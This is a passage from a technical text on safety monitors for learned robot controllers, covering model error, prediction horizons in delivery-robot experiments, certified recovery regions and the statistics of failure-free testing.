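The unknown push counts twice because it can reinforce the wrong action before the switch and oppose the fallback afterwards. The separate reductions add up to 0.253, and the reduction from all four errors together is 0.248, so adding them is nearly right in this example.

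The wrong parameter causes only a small error in the predicted state. From 0.812 under full input, the model predicts 0.905 after one period and the true value is 0.909, an error of 0.004. But the edge of the set of states from which the fallback can recover has moved by 0.091. An engineer who checks only how well a model predicts the next state can therefore trust it too much, because the larger error may be in this set.

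Manipulated sensor data are harder to allow for, because nothing limits the size of the error. A monitor can reject readings that jump, but an attacker can shift them gradually. In the worked example, false readings still obey the model exactly if their offset from the true state grows in proportion to eᵗ. An offset that starts at 0.01, small enough to pass as noise, reaches 0.32 after about 3.5 time units. No fixed margin covers this, so the monitor needs other protection, such as an independent sensor.

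### A robot that had to look further ahead

Jäger and colleagues measured the effect of model errors on their delivery robot, which must stay within 1 metre of its path. Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor predicts where the robot will be if it keeps following the proposed command for a chosen number of control periods, called the prediction horizon. If the model is right, a horizon of one control period should be enough.

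In most of the tests, the researchers replaced the learned controller with a copy of the fallback and added a fault that reversed its steering, so the robot turned away from the path when it should have turned towards it. They tested the slower and the faster of the robot's two fallbacks separately, and also let the monitor switch between them during a recovery.

The first stage was a simulation that used the same equations as the computation of the recoverable sets, except that it held each command constant for 50 milliseconds. The paths were random, and the fault lasted three seconds. Four series of 1,000 runs used the slower fallback, the faster one, both, and both with a looser rule for switching between them. A one-step prediction kept all 4,000 runs within the limit, though the largest deviation, 0.982 metres, was within 2 centimetres of it. Using both fallbacks let the monitor intervene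 later, at an average of 0.439 metres from the path, compared with 0.406 for the slower fallback alone and 0.392 for the faster one.

The second stage used Gazebo, a more realistic robot simulator, with wheel slip and a noisy rotation sensor. Position updates arrived only once per second, or every 20 control periods. The robot followed a circle with a radius of 5 metres, ten times for each setting. It exceeded the limit in every setting with a horizon of 1, 2 or 5 steps and stayed within it in every setting with 10 or 15 steps. On a wavy path with both fallbacks and 10 steps, the largest deviation in ten runs was 0.894 metres.

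The researchers also varied how far the robot had to recover before the monitor returned control, and found no systematic effect on the deviations.

The third stage repeated the circle on the real robot and added two tighter circles, with radii of about 2 and 1.1 metres. The researchers injected 5 to 10 faults for each combination of fallback and circle. The table compares the largest deviations, in metres, on the 5-metre circle, where both stages tested each fallback alone.

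| Horizon (steps) | Gazebo, slower fallback | Real robot, slower fallback | Gazebo, faster fallback | Real robot, faster fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 6.40 | 3.28 | 5.40 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.42 | 1.22 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The real robot strayed further than the simulated one in every case. At 10 steps it stayed within the limit by 6 centimetres, compared with 19 or more in the Gazebo simulation.

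The next table covers all three circles. Each pair of numbers gives the interventions and then the violations of the 1-metre limit.

| Fallback | Horizon (steps) | 5 m circle | 2 m circle | 1.1 m circle | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 1 | 6 / 5 | 8 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 11.44 |
| Slower | 5 | 5 / 3 | 14 / 6 | 5 / 4 | 1.69 |
| Slower | 10 | 25 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 0.94 |
| Slower | 15 | 7 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 0.57 |
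| Faster | 1 | 6 / 2 | 11 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 9.46 |
| Faster | 5 | 5 / 3 | 7 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 2.31 |
| Faster | 10 | 28 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 0.94 |
| Faster | 15 | 6 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 0.68 |
| Both | 1 | 6 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 10.82 |
| Both | 5 | 6 / 3 | 9 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 1.96 |
| Both | 10 | 27 / 2 | 8 / 0 | 8 / 1 | 1.11 |
| Both | 15 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 0.58 |

There were 27 violations in total with a 1-step horizon, 36 with 5 steps, 3 with 10 and none with 15. Going from 1 step to 5 made the violations much smaller but did not reduce their number.

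With a 10-step prediction, each fallback stayed within the limit when used alone, but the combination did not. The violations occurred when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. That switch also relies on a prediction, and the faster fallback can recover from fewer states. The option to switch therefore failed first when the model was wrong, although it had let the monitor wait longer in the ideal simulation.

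The one-step results involve more than one badly predicted period, because the robot would need about seven seconds at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second to get from the limit to 11.44 metres. Either the monitor left the faulty controller in control for a long time or the fallback recovered much worse than the model predicted. The published results do not separate the effects of wheel slip, delay and position errors.

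Computing time was not the problem, since even the slowest of 81,749 decisions took 4.13 milliseconds, or 8% of the control period. The robot moves about 6 millimetres in that time. Jäger and colleagues still want a proper timing analysis, because the slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average.

Finally, they let a neural network drive the robot along an urban test track. The network had learned by behaviour cloning, that is, by imitating recordings of a person driving the robot. The researchers set the prediction to 12 steps because 10 had failed on the circles, though they had not tested 12 there. In three runs with both fallbacks, the largest deviations were 0.37, 0.39 and 0.41 metres. The monitor intervened three times in total, for about a second at most, excluding activations at the start and end of the track that the researchers attribute to discontinuities.

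### What the longer horizon does

A longer prediction helps the monitor allow for model error, even though it is usually less accurate. The monitor calculates the prediction as if the proposed command will continue for the whole horizon, although the fallback can take over at the next check. If the command steers the robot outwards, a longer horizon puts the predicted state further out, so the monitor intervenes earlier. At 1 metre per second, the robot travels 5 centimetres in one period and 50 in ten. The extra 45 centimetres leave room for slip, late position updates and delay.

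The margin a monitor needs inside the certified set depends on the command. In the worked example with T = 0.05 and a certificate for |x| ≤ 0.8, a monitor accepts u = +1 up to x = 0.712 with a one-step horizon, but only up to 0.091 with ten steps. For u = 0, the two limits are 0.760 and 0.485. If the command holds the state still, the monitor accepts it anywhere in the certified set, whatever the horizon.

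A long horizon can therefore fail to detect a slow drift. Suppose the monitor uses the estimate |x| ≤ 0.95, and the learned controller proposes u = −0.93 at x = 0.93. According to the model, the state will stay at 0.93 indefinitely. If the plant is really dx/dt = 1.1x + u, the state is already past the true edge at 0.909, and predicting further ahead with the model won't show this. A longer horizon adds a lot of margin for a fault like the robot's reversed steering, but it would add less for a network that drifts slowly away from the path.

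The published algorithm also tests only the state at the end of the horizon, so a longer horizon can make the test weaker. Consider a cart that must stay below position 1 and a fallback that can brake at a rate of 2. The cart is at 0.989 and moving outwards at 0.2, so the fallback could stop it at 0.999. The learned controller proposes braking at a rate of only 1. After one period of 0.05, the cart would be at 0.998 and still moving outwards at 0.15, too fast for the fallback to stop it before position 1, so a one-step test rejects the command. If the cart keeps braking at a rate of 1 for ten periods, it passes position 1, turns around and ends up at 0.964, moving inwards, so a ten-step test of the end state alone accepts the command. The monitor can avoid this by testing every step up to the horizon.

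Jäger and colleagues thus tuned the 15-step margin by experiment, for this robot at these speeds and with this kind of fault. A heavier load or a more slippery surface could require a different number. They call the tuning heuristic and suggest including effects that the model leaves out, such as wheel slip, in the offline proof, so that a certified bound can replace the tuned margin.

The monitor's estimate of the path's curvature can be wrong too. The monitor fits a circle to nearby points on the path, using 5 points on either side in the first simulation and 30 in Gazebo and on the real robot. Noise triggers unnecessary interventions when the fit uses few points, but with many points the monitor can underestimate the curvature of a sharp bend and use a recoverable set that is too large. A circular path has the same curvature everywhere, so the circle tests provide little evidence about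 this error.

### A margin for speed alone

An earlier robot from the same group used a fixed margin instead of a prediction. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. Within the set chosen for the monitor, the fallback never let the robot stray more than 0.681 metres from the path. The robot can travel at most 0.05 metres in one control period, so the monitor used a reduced limit of 0.631 metres and tested only the present state.

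They then supervised a network whose training they had deliberately cut short. On a track with square corners, the network alone strayed up to 2.753 metres. With the monitor, the largest deviation was 0.936 metres, within the 1-metre limit but 0.255 metres more than the analysis had allowed for. The researchers attribute this to the sharp corners, which the random paths had not covered. The 0.05-metre margin correctly bounded the distance travelled in one period, but it did not allow for error in the recoverable set or for the change in the robot's heading during that period, although the set also depends on heading.

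### Certifying with the error included

The engineer needs a bound on the model error to replace a tuned margin with a certified one. One option is to include this bound in the proof. In the worked example, suppose the instability is between 1 and 1.1 and an unknown push of up to 0.05 acts on the state. The fallback then brings every state with |x| < 0.863 close to zero, whatever the true values are. A monitor that uses this smaller set can return to a one-step prediction, as long as the prediction allows for the same errors.

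In *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) define the region to estimate as all states from which the system stays within its limits and converges to a given small set under every sequence of disturbances in a stated range. They train a neural network to describe this region using simulated random disturbances, which could miss the worst case, so they then use a verifier to certify an estimate.

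When a parameter is uncertain, Jäger and colleagues intersect the regions for its different values. *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Invariant Sets and Rational Lyapunov Functions* (2016) instead searches for a single invariant set that works for every value, though the Lyapunov function may still depend on the parameter. This method requires the parameter to stay constant, so it would not cover a road surface that changes during the recovery.

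A wrong parameter can also move the equilibrium. If a constant push of 0.1 acts on the worked example, the fallback settles at x = 0.1. From x = 0.05, the state then moves away from zero and V = x² rises, so the usual proof fails even though the state still settles. *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics* recommends checking whether neighbouring trajectories approach each other, which does not require knowing the equilibrium. Near zero in the worked example, the push affects both trajectories equally, so the gap between them shrinks as before.

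Certified error bounds can be extremely small. Fici and Ducard (2026), in *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis*, studied a two-wheeled balancing robot whose controller can command up to 2.2 volts. They proved that the state stays in a small set around the equilibrium if the error in the motor voltage is at most 0.00000075 volts. In an experiment, the real robot recovered from pulses of up to 1.4 volts, nearly two million times as much. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the pulses lasted only 0.02 seconds while the proof allows the worst error at every step. Fici and Ducard note that their bound is not the largest error the robot can tolerate. But a monitor that relied on this certificate would have almost no usable protection against disturbances.

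They also computed a much larger region by simulating the fallback for 15 seconds from each state. That region agreed well with 5,000 random simulations and with two hardware tests, but the proof for disturbances doesn't cover it.

For the delivery robot, including the error in the certification would mean adding slip and delay to a computation that already took about 100 minutes per fallback configuration. The resulting set might also be too small to be useful.

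### Measuring the error during operation

A monitor can use a larger set in normal operation if it detects when the machine no longer matches the model. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) estimates the mismatch by comparing the measured motion with the motion the model predicts for the same input, then filters out fast fluctuations. Because the calculation includes the actual input, a faulty learned controller does not distort the estimate. The monitor switches to the fallback when the estimated mismatch exceeds a threshold or when the state is about to leave a safety envelope.

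The fallback then uses an estimate of the mismatch to cancel part of it. Wang and colleagues prove that the real state stays within a distance ε of the state an ideal model predicts, and they shrink the certified ellipsoid by ε to get the envelope. In one simulation with a software fault and two physical faults, the state left the envelope for a while after the switch but stayed inside the original ellipsoid.

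In 5,000 simulated runs of an aircraft model, the monitor detected a physical fault within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of cases. It missed a fault that caused a disturbance at 150 hertz, because the filter removed most of the signal. When a fault is missed this way, only the envelope triggers the switch.

The distance ε covers the model error after the switch. The proof also requires the state to be inside the envelope when the fallback takes over, and assumes that the monitor checks the state continuously. A monitor that checks once per period needs additional distance for the learned controller's last action, because ε is already reserved for the model error. Wang and colleagues also assume that the engineer knows how large the mismatch can become after a fault, and that no sensor or actuator fails.

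Some model errors are hard to detect until the state is far from equilibrium. If the true plant in the worked example is dx/dt = 1.1x + u, the mismatch is 0.1x, which is only 0.005 at x = 0.05. It grows to 0.08 at x = 0.8, but by then the state is already close to the boundary of the region of attraction.

*Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters*, a paper from October 2026, describes a controller that estimates unknown constant parameters while bringing a system back within its limits. The guaranteed recovery time does not depend on the true parameters, but the effort needed to achieve it does, so a fallback with limited actuators may not be able to supply that effort. The guarantee also requires a known bound on the error of the first estimate.

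### Learning the error from data

Engineers can also replace the model with measurements. In *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data*, Tacchi, Lian and Jones (2024) start with a fixed set of measured states and their rates of change, and a bound M on how quickly the rate can vary from one state to another. They then search for a Lyapunov function that decreases for every system consistent with the measurements and the bound.

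Suppose we don't know the equation in the worked example but have measured that the fallback moves the state at a rate of −0.3 at x = 0.7. If M = 1.2, the rate at a distance d from 0.7 is at most −0.3 + 1.2d, so the state must move inwards everywhere between 0.45 and 0.95. If the measured rate could be wrong by 0.1, this range shrinks to between 0.54 and 0.86, so sensor error reduces the certified set.

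Close to the equilibrium, the rates are small and each measurement covers only a short distance, so Tacchi and colleagues need a small region already known to be safe. In one test with two state variables, they started from a square 0.2 wide and used 200 measurements to extend the estimate to most of a square 2 wide, leaving out a corner where the system appeared to be unstable.

Unlike the Gaussian-process method, this one gives a deterministic guarantee, but only if M is large enough. With M = 0.5 in the worked example, the same measurement would appear to prove that the fallback recovers from every state up to 1.3. Measurements on dry ground also cannot be used to predict wheel slip on wet ground unless the engineer has a separate bound on how much the dynamics can change.

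## What tests without failures show

Several of the monitors described so far rely partly on tests in which nothing went wrong. Nesti and colleagues left out the pendulum monitor's prediction partly because no failure had occurred. The main evidence for Jäger and colleagues' 15-step horizon is that their robot never broke its limit in 70 hardware interventions. "No failure in n tests, so it is safe" is a sound argument only if all of the following hold:

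- There were enough tests for the failure rate that matters.
- The outcome of one test did not depend on the outcome of another.
- The conditions were like those of use.
- Nobody has changed the system since.
- The testers would have noticed a failure.
- Nobody is trying to cause one.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about systems with machine-learning components. They distinguish reasons to believe a claim is false, such as an accident, from reasons to doubt the support for it, such as learning that all the tests took place on dry ground. A gap in the list above is a reason of the second kind, because the system may still be safe even though the tests no longer show it.

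### How many tests are enough

Suppose that every test fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n tests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, we reject every value of p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest value that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n when n is large, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability |
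|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 28 | 10.1% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that if the failure rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

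For a machine that runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). To show that λ is at most one per billion hours, a common requirement for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft, engineers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is 342,000 years for one machine, or 342 years for a thousand. If one failure occurs during the test, they need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

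*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take, on average, to see a failure in testing. For a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour mission, the average wait is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce it to 114 years.

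They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fit a trend to the failure rates as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the extrapolation implied that meeting the target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The other is to test faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, but a system with ten inputs per second would need over a million years. The pendulum's controller acts 250 times per second. A simulator can run faster than the real machine, but errors in its model can make the results wrong.

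Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working if it has already run for t₀ hours without a failure. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

The chance that the system runs another t₀ hours without failure is therefore only one half. An engineer who wants even odds of a billion more hours of failure-free operation must first observe that many hours without a failure.

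### Two clean records from the same robot

Jäger and colleagues tested their monitor on a wavy path in the Gazebo simulator, using both fallbacks and a 10-step prediction. It intervened 28 times without a violation of the 1-metre limit. According to the table, the violation rate per intervention could still have been about 10%. On the real robot, the same setup produced 3 violations in 43 interventions, a rate of 7%.

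This result would have been unsurprising even with a perfect simulator. A system with a 7% violation rate has about a 13% chance of completing 28 interventions without a violation. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance that the next 43 would also be free of violations was only 28/(28 + 43), or 39%.

The simulated tests with a one-step prediction were misleading for a different reason. None of the 4,000 runs, each with an injected fault, broke the limit. This gives an upper bound of 0.075% on the violation rate per run, and the same formula gives a 98.8% chance that another 48 runs would all pass. On the real robot, 27 of 48 interventions (56%) ended in a violation. Even a million simulated runs would not have predicted this, because the simulator used the same equations as the proof and therefore left out the same effects, such as wheel slip.

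Small samples also make it hard to compare setups. With a 10-step prediction, the slower fallback alone had no violations in 41 interventions, and the faster one alone had none in 45. All three violations occurred when the monitor could use both. If the three setups had the same violation rate, there would be an 11% chance that all three violations would occur in the same setup, so the counts alone are weak evidence that the combination is worse. The recordings are better evidence because they show the robot breaking the limit after a switch to the faster fallback.

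For the 15-step horizon, 70 interventions without a violation give an upper bound of 4.2% on the violation rate, but only if that rate is the same for all the fallbacks and circles. The setup with both fallbacks contributed 24 of the 70, which on their own give a bound of 11.7%, so they don't rule out the 7% rate that the same setup showed with 10 steps. The bound ignores how close the robot came to the limit. The largest deviation in those 24 interventions was only 0.58 metres, which is encouraging, but turning that into a failure rate would require an assumption about how often much larger deviations occur.

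### Why a run is not an intervention

The 28 simulated interventions came from ten runs. The upper bound on the chance of a violation is 25.9% per run, or 10.1% per intervention. The two bounds agree if the interventions are independent, because an average of 2.8 interventions per run, at 10.1% each, gives a 25.9% chance of at least one violation. But a well-trained network might trigger an intervention only once in a hundred runs, and 10.1% per intervention would then mean about 0.1% per run.

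Interventions also differ in how much they test the fallback. On the real robot, the number of interventions for each combination of settings and path ranged from 1 to 28. One intervention lasted about a minute. Another was a false alarm that lasted a single control period, caused when the robot's software replanned the path and the curvature jumped. It barely tested the fallback, but a count of clean interventions would include it as a success. Such a count also leaves out cases where the monitor should have intervened but didn't, so testers need to record violations per hour or per kilometre too.

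### Tests that share a cause

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give several reasons why consecutive tests can fail together. A system may receive a series of similar inputs that it handles wrongly, a first failure may corrupt its internal state, or its surroundings may become steadily more demanding. For a robot, a badly calibrated sensor could affect every intervention in a run.

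A companion paper, Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), uses a model with two numbers. One is the overall failure probability x, and the other is the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one did. The probability of n clean tests is then

(1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

If the tests are independent, λ equals x and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ = 1, all tests have the same outcome and the formula gives 1 − x for any n, so a thousand tests without failures give the same bound as one. With λ = 0.5, the bound from 28 interventions without failures rises from 10.1% under independence to 16.5%.

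Salako and Zhao also found that for an assessor who doubts that the test results are independent, a series without failures can give less confidence than a series with a few. One possible explanation is that a success after a failure shows that failures don't always persist, so the successes count as more or less separate pieces of evidence. After a series without failures, the assessor still can't tell whether the system is reliable or the tests all repeated one lucky outcome.

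### When the network changes

Engineers can retrain the learned controller without repeating the proof for the fallback, but the old test results may no longer apply. Zhao and colleagues note that a safety subsystem's chance of success depends on the situations that the machine-learning part creates for it. A retrained network may drive the system toward the edge of the region faster or from another direction, so the monitor may have to handle states that the earlier tests didn't cover.

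Changing the monitor has a similar effect. After the violations with 10 steps, Jäger and colleagues used 12 steps for the neural network's test drive. The only results for that setting are three interventions without a violation, which give an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. The 10-step and 15-step results make a low rate more plausible, but using them requires an argument about how the three settings are related. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) formalises such arguments for autonomous vehicles. An assessor who can justify a belief about how the new failure rate compares with the old one can reuse part of the old evidence.

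### Failures that leave no trace

A monitor can wrongly classify a state as safe without the test ending in failure. Suppose that the fallback in the worked example can use only a fifth of the actuator's range, so it recovers only from |x| < 0.2, but the monitor treats |x| ≤ 0.3 as safe. At x = 0.25 the monitor leaves the learned controller in control, although the fallback could no longer recover. If the learned controller then applies u = −1, the state returns toward zero and the test ends without a failure.

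To find such errors, engineers can save every state the monitor accepted and simulate the fallback from each one, preferably after one more period of the worst action. One uneventful run then provides thousands of tests of the monitor, although they are not independent because neighbouring states in a run are nearly the same.

### A state near the edge and a harmful action

As with the pendulum, ordinary tests rarely expose a missing margin, because a failure requires the state to be near the edge when the controller takes a harmful action. In the worked example with a control period of 0.05, the state-only limit is 0.902. If the monitor uses 0.95 instead, the system becomes unrecoverable only when x is between 0.902 and 0.95 at a check and the learned controller then pushes outwards hard enough. From 0.92, for instance, u has to be at least 0.64.

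Suppose the state is in this band in one period out of a thousand, and the network proposes a strong outward push in one period out of a thousand, independently of the state. The two then coincide about once in a million periods, and a test of 10,000 periods has a 99% chance of missing it. The pendulum's control period is 4 milliseconds, so failures would be 67 minutes apart on average, and a demonstration lasting several minutes would probably show none.

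The state being near the edge and the network pushing outwards need not be independent events. A good network pushes inwards near the edge, so the two coincide even less often. A faulty network may push outwards for many periods in a row and so bring the state to the edge itself. The failure rate in normal operation is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when the network develops a fault.

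An attacker who controls the network's output can arrange both events. Starting from x = 0, full outward input takes the state to 0.916 after 13 periods, which the monitor accepts, and to 1.014 after 14. From some other starting states, the same input makes the state jump over the narrow band, and the monitor catches it in time. But an attacker who can read the state can adjust one action so that x lands in the band. Clean tests in normal operation can't bound the probability of this, however many are run, because the attacker decides when it happens.

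### Looking for the failure on purpose

Like the attacker, a tester can place the state at 0.95 and apply u = +1 for one period, which exposes the faulty limit on the first attempt. When engineers can't work out the worst case by hand, they can search for it in several ways.

Fault injection tests a monitor by deliberately supplying harmful actions. In the 2026 experiments with the delivery robot, reversing the steering showed within 48 interventions that the one-step setting was unsafe, while the monitor intervened only three times during the neural network's test drive. However, fault injection tests only the faults someone thought of.

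**Adversarial search** adjusts the state or the input step by step to make a failure more likely. It found dangerous states for the microgrid's network, which had run without trouble in ordinary tests. In Li and colleagues' 2025 quadrotor tests, it found violations of the Lyapunov conditions that random simulation had not revealed.

The 3/n bound does not apply to a search that finds no failures, because the search does not draw its tests at random from normal use. One way to judge such a result is to run the same search on a monitor with a known flaw, such as the limit of 0.95 above. If the search misses that flaw, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

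**Rare-event sampling** also produces failures on purpose, but then weights them to estimate the failure rate in normal use. In the example above, a simulator could put the state in the dangerous band in half of the tests and, independently, apply a harmful action in half of them. Each event is then 500 times as common as in normal use. A failure that needs both is 250,000 times as common, so each observed failure gets a weight of 1/250,000. If 25 of 100 tests fail, the estimated rate in normal use is 0.25/250,000, or one in a million. Ordinary testing would need about a million periods to see one failure.

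The correction requires knowing how common the two events really are. If the state is in the band ten times as often as the engineer believes, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The method also misses any kind of failure that the modified simulation never produces.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues tested agents trained to control a simulated humanoid and a simulated car. Random testing could miss failures entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computing as training had. They learned where to look for failures from less robust versions of the same agent, which failed more often in related ways. Their method took minutes to hours, instead of days, to find failures and estimate the failure rate.

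### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/n bound doesn't account for anything known before the tests, such as a proof for the fallback. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge by assigning a probability to each possible failure rate before the tests, then updating these probabilities with the results. But few engineers can justify a full set of starting probabilities, and when no test fails, the answer depends heavily on the ones they choose.

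In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is at most some target ε. The method then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits these beliefs and reports the one that gives the least support to the claim.

Zhao and colleagues consider an autonomous vehicle that is claimed to cause fatal accidents at a rate below p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013. The developers aimed for a rate a hundred times lower, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Before the road tests, the assessor believes with probability θ that they achieved it.

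The least favourable assumption places the rate exactly at ε if the developers succeeded, and practically at p if they did not. A rate far above p would be less of a problem, because the tests would soon expose it. After n miles without a fatality, the probability that the claim is true is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The classical bound requires 275 million miles of driving to reach 95% confidence. With strong prior evidence (θ = 0.9), the vehicle needs 69 million miles, about a quarter of that distance. With weak prior evidence (θ = 0.1), it needs 476 million, more than the classical bound requires.

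This method can't support a claim of a rate below ε, however many miles the vehicle drives, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the rate is lower than that. Even 69 million miles is a lot of driving, so the method is more practical for modest targets. For robots that inspect offshore rigs, with ε at one failure per 10,000 miles and p at one per 1,000, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough if θ = 0.9.

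The same formula applies to the delivery robot's 70 clean interventions with a 15-step horizon. Suppose the target is a violation rate of 0.1% per intervention and the claim is that the rate is below 5%. The tests raise the lower bound on the claim's probability to 99.7% if θ = 0.9, but only to 79% if θ = 0.1.

Much therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify θ. For a monitor, the natural evidence is its proof and the record of earlier monitors verified in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier products succeeded, and we knew nothing beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A value of 0.9 thus requires eight earlier successes and no failures. Success means that the product actually met its reliability target, which can take years of operation to establish. Littlewood and Strigini also doubt that engineers have a good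 way to measure whether a new product is similar enough to the old ones. For very demanding targets, they expected combined evidence to give more confidence than tests alone, but not dramatically more.

### What tests add to a proof

Testing is still useful. One genuine failure disproves a claim of safety, and a few tests are enough to expose a large error. If half of all interventions ended in a violation, the chance of five in a row without one would be only 3%. A proof covers rare combinations that no test will reach, but it can be completely wrong about the real machine if the model is wrong. A few tests on hardware are good at catching that kind of mistake.

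Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analyse this division of labour mathematically in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. At the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, for example, the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up.

If both channels are complex, we can't simply multiply their failure probabilities. A situation that is difficult for one is probably difficult for the other, so two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands will generally fail together more often than once in a million. But a very simple channel may be perfect, in the sense that it will never fail, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel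 is not perfect. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so the failure probability is at most

p_A × p_B.

If no single cause affects both channels, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand and p_B is the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. This bound holds even if an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Random tests can estimate p_A down to about 1 in 10,000, while the evidence for p_B comes mainly from proofs and analysis. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for causes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. If that term is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000.

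A learned controller with a monitor and a fallback has a similar structure. Suppose about 3,000 clean runs show that the network alone breaks a limit in at most one run in 1,000. If the engineers can also justify a 99% probability that the monitor and fallback are perfect, and the same allowance for common causes, the result for the whole system is again about 2 in 100,000. Supporting this figure only by testing the whole system would take about 150,000 clean runs.

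However, perfection refers to the real machine, not its model. The delivery robot's one-step monitor came with a proof but was imperfect on hardware, so p_B was 1 and the product gave no benefit over p_A. According to Littlewood and Rushby, once testing reveals a failure, engineers can no longer claim the channel is perfect and have to replace it. That claim is weak from the start for a state-only monitor without a calculated margin, because nobody has ruled out the action that would defeat it.

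Common causes of failure are a particular concern in a monitored controller because the network and the monitor often use the same sensors. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident in which an Airbus A330's software mishandled false spikes in its angle-of-attack data. They also describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks still held fuel. A separate computer was monitoring the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that computer's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, and it wrongly treated one of them as healthy.

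### What the aviation standard asks for

Aviation engineers call this kind of architecture run-time assurance. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21) presents it as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. The 2017 edition covered only unmanned aircraft, but the title of the 2021 edition, which ASTM still lists as active, refers to aircraft systems in general.

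The scope in the AI Standards Hub's entry for the standard (2021) includes requirements and best practices for determining the safe boundaries and coverage of the run-time assurance system. The system's components must meet the design assurance level that a safety assessment sets for them. The scope does not specify how many failure-free tests would be enough. Under this approach, the strongest evidence must come from the components that protect the aircraft, such as the monitor, and a long failure-free record for the learned controller can't replace that evidence.
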